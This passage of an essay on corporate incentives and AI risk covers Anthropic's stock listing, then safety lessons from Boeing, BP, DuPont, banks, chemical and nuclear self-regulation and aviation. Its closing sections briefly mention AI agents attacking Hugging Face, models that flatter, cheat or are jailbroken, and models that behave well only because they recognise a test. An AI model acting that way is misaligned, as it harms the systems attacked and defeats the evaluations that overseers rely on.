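Two months later, investors bought 980 million Anthropic shares even though the company had warned them of existential risks. They paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had first proposed. The shares closed 17 percent higher on the first day, while the main American indexes fell by 2 percent or more. Protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters and near the Nasdaq exchange, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

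Some investors surely treated the warning as standard prospectus language, but an investor who believed every word could still have bought the shares. In the formula, a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe lowers the value of a share from $25 to $20, whether the company is Anthropic or a supermarket chain. A small investor who refused to buy Anthropic shares would not have protected their other savings or made the catastrophe noticeably less likely.

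Index funds have to buy whatever enters the index they copy, and CNA's *Anthropic's historic debut to put AI's promise and peril on Wall St* cites an estimate that such funds would account for about 28 percent of the shares on offer. Other buyers may have been afraid of missing out. Since the offering covered only about 6 percent of the company, the price depended on a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers.

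The high price doesn't prove that investors approved of the founders' control either. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran valued Anthropic at nearly $1.5 trillion, close to its price at listing, but called the voting arrangement "deviously self-serving" and wanted a much larger discount for it. The listing does show that a plain warning of existential risk won't by itself stop a frontier AI company from raising a record amount in a public offering.

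Shareholders can still put pressure on Anthropic through its share price. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. "They've got to get to profitability soon," the investor Bill Gunderson told Reuters. Public shareholders cannot vote Amodei out for ignoring such advice. But if the share price halved, Anthropic would have to issue twice as many shares to raise the same amount, and employees who are paid partly in shares might look for other jobs. A falling price would test Amodei's pledge not to yield to business pressure more than the listing did.

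### Investors who sell the computers

Anthropic sold an additional $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Financial Express' *AI bubble about to burst?* reports that Nvidia agreed to buy about $10 billion of these shares, and that several of the investors are also Anthropic's suppliers and customers.

Investors that also sell to Anthropic can lose money in two ways if it slows down. For example, a chipmaker might own $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and expect to sell it $50 billion of chips, half of which is profit. If a slowdown reduced both the share price and the orders by 10 percent, the chipmaker would lose $1 billion on the shares and $2.5 billion in profit. It would want Anthropic to keep expanding even if an ordinary shareholder thought the company was spending too much. Google's interests are more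 mixed, because it also sells competing models and might gain customers from Anthropic's delay.

A supplier can influence a company without votes by offering scarce chips or better terms to customers that plan to grow quickly. By November Anthropic had made nearly $900 billion in computing commitments. About $70 billion of that falls due within a year, or almost $6 billion a month, and much of it is payable even during a pause.

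## What older industries show

Companies had to weigh safety against money and competition long before AI companies existed, and lawsuits and public inquiries have forced some of them to hand over internal records. Six cases each test one of the restraints on AI companies. Boeing had a valuable reputation and a strong rival, BP had publicly put safety first, and DuPont could expect lawsuits over the harm it did. Banks before the 2008 financial crisis had attentive shareholders and executives who owned a lot of stock. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear operators each set up a scheme to regulate themselves.

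### Boeing's good reasons to be careful

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with new engines that would burn about 15 percent less fuel. The next summer American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but instead it put larger engines on the 737, a 1960s design, and called the result the 737 MAX.

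The new engines tended to push the plane's nose up in certain maneuvers, so Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that airline pilots would react within about four seconds. Employees also planned to play down that MCAS was new, because regulators might otherwise have demanded more pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training.

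The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a missed warning before the first crash. On October 28, 2018, a bad sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. The captain didn't record in the maintenance log that they had used the switches. The next day, a new crew in the same plane countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

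The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then estimated that, without a repair, the flaw could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report on the 737 MAX, blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and lack of openness as well as the FAA's weak oversight. They also listed production pressures and a "culture of concealment" among the main causes, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

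US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. Boeing's direct costs were roughly $20 billion, and customers cancelled many orders. The board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million.

Boeing had a strong enough incentive to be careful, but it misjudged the danger. Simulator training would have cost it $300 million if the promised discount had applied to 300 aircraft. A 2 percent chance of losing $20 billion is an expected loss of $400 million, so even a purely selfish company should have accepted the training if it had thought the risk was that high. Making MCAS compare both sensors, as Boeing eventually did, would probably have cost even less. Boeing was also worth more than $200 billion before the second crash, so it could not expect bankruptcy to limit its losses.

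Concern for its reputation gives a company a reason to prevent the accidents it expects, but it gives much less protection against an accident that managers have convinced themselves will not happen. Competition from a rival's new aircraft gave Boeing's managers a motive to believe that an accident would not happen.

In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, another page of their book's online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that cutting corners often helps companies compete. They doubt that doing so made Boeing less competitive. They probably understate what the crashes cost Boeing, which lost over $35 billion from 2019 to 2024, although the pandemic and other problems account for much of that. But they are right that a company can survive such a scandal without fully correcting its habits. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in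 flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it in place.

### BP's excellent injury record

A company can also work hard at safety and measure the wrong thing. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken its falling injury rate for evidence that its refineries were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents. *Process safety* means preventing fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous materials, and a plant can neglect it for years without anyone getting hurt.

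Tony Hayward became BP's chief executive that year and promised to focus "like a laser" on safety. Three years later, on April 20, 2010, managers from BP and its contractor Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. They congratulated the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. That evening the well blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

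On the day of the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the crew misread a pressure test that should have shown that the cement in the well was not holding. Earlier that day, BP had sent home a team of contractors without having them examine the cement, which saved about $128,000 and at least nine hours. The well was weeks behind schedule, and the rig cost around $1 million a day. A presidential commission found in 2011 that many of the decisions that made a blowout more likely also saved time and money, but it didn't claim that anyone had knowingly traded safety for speed.

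Seven good years were very weak evidence about the danger of a blowout. A rig with a 1 in 200 chance of a blowout each year has about a 97 percent chance of going seven years without one, and a rig ten times safer has a 99.7 percent chance.

The 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill cost BP about $65 billion. Transocean, the rig's owner, nevertheless called 2010 its best year ever for safety and paid executives bonuses partly on that basis. The executives gave the bonuses away after public criticism. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it treated a model's improving scores on everyday honesty as evidence that the model would never help anyone build a weapon.

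BP could pay for the spill and Boeing for the crashes, so the judgment-proof problem explains neither disaster. Self-interest should work best at preventing harms that a company can pay for, but it did not prevent these.

### Why it may have paid DuPont to pollute

At DuPont, self-interest seems to have failed for a different reason. The company used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By the early 1980s its scientists knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. After a study found defects in the fetuses of exposed rats, DuPont moved women out of the unit that used the chemical. In 1984 it learned that C8 had reached the drinking water of nearby towns, but did not tell residents.

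In May 1984 DuPont's executives considered whether to stop using C8, keep using it but burn the waste, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favored stopping, but the executives carried on, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, reconstruct this choice from documents that DuPont had to produce in court. They convert every amount into its 1984 value, since a company would much rather pay a dollar in thirty years than pay it today. At the interest rate they use, 9.8 percent, the $670 million that DuPont paid in 2017 to settle about 3,500 lawsuits was worth only about $31 million in 1984. Their main results are:

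| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profits from continuing to use C8 | About $1.1 billion |
| Burning the waste | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 neighbors | At least $369 million |
| Legal penalties that DuPont eventually paid | About $100 million |

The $369 million is a low estimate because it covers only six diseases in the closest water districts and leaves out damage to the environment. Even by this estimate, burning the waste would have cost about a twentieth as much as the harm. DuPont could have burned it and kept the profits from Teflon.

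For shareholders, however, burning the waste was worthwhile only if it saved more than $18.8 million in expected penalties. If DuPont thought it had a 10 percent chance of paying $100 million, the expected penalty was $10 million and polluting was cheaper. Burning the waste was cheaper only if that chance was above about 19 percent.

Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales think it was below 19 percent because several unlikely things had to happen before DuPont paid. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took a farmer's case and pursued the issue for almost twenty years. DuPont's own lawyer wrote frank emails without realizing that opponents could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people who had been exposed to a poison sue for the cost of medical checks. The plaintiffs' lawyers used settlement money to pay residents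 to take part in a health study, which linked C8 to the six diseases. If these four events were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four happening would be about 6 percent.

This argument probably understates the risk that DuPont faced, because the company might also have been caught in other ways, for example if an employee had talked or if 3M, which supplied the chemical, had published its own studies. The calculation also leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation. If that had cost as much as the legal penalties, the break-even chance would fall to about 9 percent. The calculation therefore makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that polluting was the profitable choice.

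DuPont's interest would have differed from the public's even if its executives had been certain of paying every penalty, because the penalties amounted to only 27 percent of the lowest estimate of the harm.

DuPont could have paid for the harm, but it benefited from delay and secrecy. In 1991 its executives turned down a request to study the effects of the chemical C8 further and decided to "do the study after we are sued." By the time the story came out, the executives of the 1980s had died, retired or escaped notice. An AI catastrophe might come too quickly for delay to protect anyone in this way. Secrecy is a closer parallel, since an AI company may be the only one that knows what its models did in testing.

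### Banks with attentive shareholders

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many experts would have expected the safest banks to be those whose boards served shareholders well and whose chief executives owned a lot of stock. The crisis gave researchers an unusual chance to test this across many companies.

In *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), the economists Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz compared the share returns of large banks in many countries from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks with boards that were more shareholder-friendly by the usual measures, such as having more independent directors, had worse returns. So did the banks whose shares had risen most in 2006.

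*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) examines how much of their own money chief executives had at stake in 95 American banks. The median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times his total pay for 2006. Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse, which is the opposite of what we would expect if such holdings made people careful. A one standard deviation increase in the value at stake went with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower. Stock options and cash bonuses, which critics often blame for the crisis, did not predict worse results.

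These chief executives kept their shares and lost fortunes in the crisis, which suggests that they did not see it coming. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the executives took risks they mistakenly believed were good for shareholders.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) argue instead that pay did encourage excessive risk, at the expense of long-term shareholders. This view is plausible partly because executives can earn a great deal before a crash. The law professor Lucian Bebchuk and two colleagues calculated that from 2000 to 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. They lost a lot when their banks failed, but most still had enough money to absorb the loss.

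Even a bank that judged its risks correctly could have had reason to gamble. The average bank in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample had about $6.70 of its shareholders' money behind every $100 of assets. Suppose such a bank, with $100 of assets, takes a gamble with a 90 percent chance of earning $4 and a 10 percent chance of losing $50. The gamble loses $1.40 on average. But shareholders can lose only their $6.70, so they gain $2.93 on average, while lenders and taxpayers lose $4.33.

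Both studies show correlations from a single crisis, and banks differ from AI companies, especially in how much they borrow. Still, the studies are some of the best evidence on whether leaders with large shareholdings avoid disaster, because the researchers could compare banks by how much their leaders had at stake. The results don't support the hope that Amodei's $23 billion of shares will make Anthropic safer.

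### Self-regulation without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that Americans blamed the whole chemical industry for such accidents and barely distinguished between companies. Any one manufacturer could therefore ruin the reputation they all shared, and frontier AI companies are in much the same position now.

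In 1989 the chemical industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program all its members had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing pollution but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress, and through the 1990s the association didn't expel any company for falling short.

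King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program improved faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 American plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and counted a plant as dirty for its type if it emitted more than predicted.

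Members were dirtier than other companies at the start, and in one version of the analysis they then improved more slowly. In a stricter version, which allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was too small to rule out chance. Neither version showed any benefit from membership. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully advertise large reductions they might have made anyway.

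King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism. A dirty company gains more than a clean one from joining a program that makes all members look alike, and once it joins, outsiders put less pressure on it to improve. Cunningham (1994) had already warned of such weaknesses in *Policing Pollution*, a report for an Australian government research council.

Two later studies by the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger measured the program's effects on pollution and accidents. One, published in 2013, found that members' plants emitted about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the program. The other found that membership reduced accidents at plants by more than two thirds. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its own staff, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbors. If both results are right, self-regulation helped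 companies avoid their own losses but did not reduce the pollution that harmed their neighbors.

The association later became stricter. In 2002 it told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that it had introduced a new management system and a compulsory security program with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). A federal report gave King and Lenox's research some of the credit for improving the program, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

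### Self-regulation with a regulator behind it

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title describes the operators' position, since an accident at any reactor could turn the public against all of them, and federal law already made them share the cost of one another's accidents.

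INPO sends a team of its own staff and engineers from other companies to inspect each plant about every two years. The team grades the plant, and chief executives learn their rankings at an annual meeting. A poor grade embarrasses executives in front of their peers and can raise the plant's insurance premiums. If a company still refuses to improve, INPO can go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a reactor down.

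The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has seldom needed to share its assessments with the regulator. King and Lenox report that it had done so twice, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet" because operators behaved differently knowing it was there.

The two schemes differed in several ways at once:

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
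|---|---|---|
| Who checked a member | The member itself | Engineers from outside the company |
| Consequences of doing badly | Gentle pressure | Embarrassment, higher premiums, a possible shutdown |
| Members | Up to 160 in King and Lenox's data | Every company operating a commercial reactor, a much smaller group |
| Competition among members | Strong | Weak, since most were local monopolies |

American reactors became much more reliable in the 1980s. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one in 1990. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. All the operators belonged to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. INPO's inspectors and the government's also both missed severe damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that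 acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

Competition does not have to ruin a system of self-regulation that already has outside inspectors and a regulator who can close a plant, so weak competition may not be the most important difference between the schemes. A monopoly that closes a reactor for repairs doesn't lose its customers to a rival, but about half of American reactors later passed from regulated monopolies to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the rest and found that safety improved at the ones that changed hands. A reactor earns money only while it runs, which gives its owner a reason to avoid the faults that stop it.

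That makes the inspections and penalties the more likely explanation for INPO's success. King and Lenox similarly suggest that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can discover and punish failures, though they offer this as a hypothesis because they studied only one program. A trade association struggles to punish its members because antitrust law limits what competitors can do to each other.

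A standards body for frontier AI would have fewer members than INPO, and their reputations are just as closely linked. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do the inspections. The US government also took Claude Fable 5 off the market within days, although it had to rely on an export law. But AI companies still lack a regulator with the expertise and clear authority to act on what inspectors find. Without one, they could easily end up with something closer to Responsible Care.

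### The companies that had no disaster

People study Boeing, BP and DuPont because something went badly wrong at each, so they are a poor guide to how often companies fail. Investigators found schedule pressure before the 737 MAX crashes and the Deepwater Horizon explosion, but most manufacturers and drillers face it, and most of their projects don't end in disaster. If nine out of ten projects run late, investigators will usually find delays before an accident even if delays don't cause accidents.

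Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont partly because such a respected, long-established company seemed unlikely to behave this way. Choosing such a case is a good way to show that the behavior is possible, but not how common it is. The studies of banks and of Responsible Care are better evidence of how common it is, because they include companies that did well.

Commercial aviation is the strongest evidence that an industry can compete hard and still become safer. In 2024, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated the risk of dying on an airline flight worldwide. It fell from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, making flying about 39 times safer, even though the later period includes both 737 MAX crashes. American airlines competed fiercely on price after Congress deregulated them in 1978,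 and they kept getting safer.

Competition was only part of the reason for this record. A crash kills the airline's customers and employees, and news of it spreads worldwide within hours. Independent investigators then look for the cause and publish what they find. In 1954, after two British Comet jets broke up in the air, engineers recovered wreckage from the sea. They also put a complete fuselage in a tank of water and varied the pressure until it split. The test showed that repeated flights had weakened the metal around openings in the cabin, and other manufacturers, including Boeing, applied the finding.

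Airlines learn from near misses too. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, usually without a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. Regulators must certify an aircraft type before it carries passengers, and they can ground it afterward. Victims' families can sue. An airline that wants to save money on maintenance therefore has to contend with pilots, regulators and victims' families.

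The 737 MAX shows how much can still go wrong. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the plane had met the regulations, and the House committee took this as evidence that the regulations needed fixing. Even so, the system stopped the danger after two crashes instead of the 16 that the FAA's estimate allowed for.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people mostly discover how to be safe by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. A rule that forbids anything until someone proves it harmless, which he called "trial without error", prevents the mistakes but also the discoveries. For example, nobody could have proved in 1920 that flying would be safe, because people learned how to make it safe by flying.

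Wildavsky also pointed out that caution can harm people. A regulator who delays a drug may prevent some injuries from side effects, but patients who need it may die in the meantime. Most new things both create and reduce danger, so a person who looks only at the danger they create will often choose the less safe option. He compared this to jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run and lowers it the rest of the time.

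Wildavsky accepted that people should act in advance where they know what the danger is and how to prevent it. Where they don't, he thought they should keep their trials small and varied, and build up the money, knowledge and flexibility to recover from surprises. His view is a reasonable reply to anyone who wanted to stop AI at an early stage, because developers learned about flattery, cheating and jailbreaks largely by putting models to use, and no committee could have listed all these problems beforehand.

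The philosopher Robert Goodin had earlier objected, in a debate about nuclear power, that trial and error is a bad method when an error could be disastrous and irreversible. Suppose a technology starts with a 10 percent yearly chance of a terrible accident, and each accident teaches engineers enough to halve the risk. On average, the first accident comes after 10 years, the second 20 years later and the third 40 years after that. After 70 years and three accidents, the yearly risk is down to 1.25 percent. But if the first accident would kill everyone, the risk stays at 10 percent a year until it happens, because engineers have no earlier accident to learn from.

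An AI accident could kill a million people and still leave survivors who would learn a great deal from it. Trial and error would then work in Wildavsky's sense, but few people would agree beforehand to accept so many deaths.

To learn from an error, people must survive it, notice it and find its cause, and the lesson must still apply to whatever they build next. The Lion Air crew survived their emergency and landed in Jakarta, but the next crew did not learn how they had done it. DuPont's neighbors drank water contaminated with C8 for decades without knowing the chemical existed. At BP, small accidents had different causes from large ones, so preventing falls taught the company very little about blowouts.

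AI companies met these conditions fairly well after the break-ins of summer 2026, which did limited harm and led them to change how they train and test models. But some of the break-ins went unnoticed or undisclosed for months.

### How far AI resembles aviation

Amodei told Congress that, like cars and airplanes, the powerful AI models of the near future would be very useful but could be lethal if badly designed, and that they should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release. Yudkowsky and Soares find this comparison disingenuous from someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe for civilization at 10 to 25 percent.

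The recommendation to test is sensible, but aircraft are much easier to test than AI models. An airline flies the same certified aircraft model for decades, and airlines together operate more than 35 million flights a year. What investigators learn from a crash applies to thousands of nearly identical planes. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A lesson from one AI model may carry over to the next, but the developer can't be sure, because the new model can do things the old one could not.

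An AI model may also behave well only because it has recognized a test, whereas metal fatigue is the same whether or not an engineer is watching. A flaw in a popular model is present in every copy at once, while a crash destroys one aircraft.

Some differences favor the AI companies. DuPont hid what it knew about C8, while Anthropic warns investors about its technology. Boeing's managers played down MCAS, but OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. AI developers can also correct software within days, whereas airlines may need years to replace a faulty part across a fleet.

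Barnett and Reig Torra's figures imply that the risk of flying halved about every nine years. Bringing the low end of Amodei's estimate down to the bridge engineers' standard would take a little over 13 halvings, or about 120 years at that pace. To do it within ten years, AI developers would have to reduce risk 12 times as fast as the airlines did, without any equivalent of the fatal crashes that airlines learned from.
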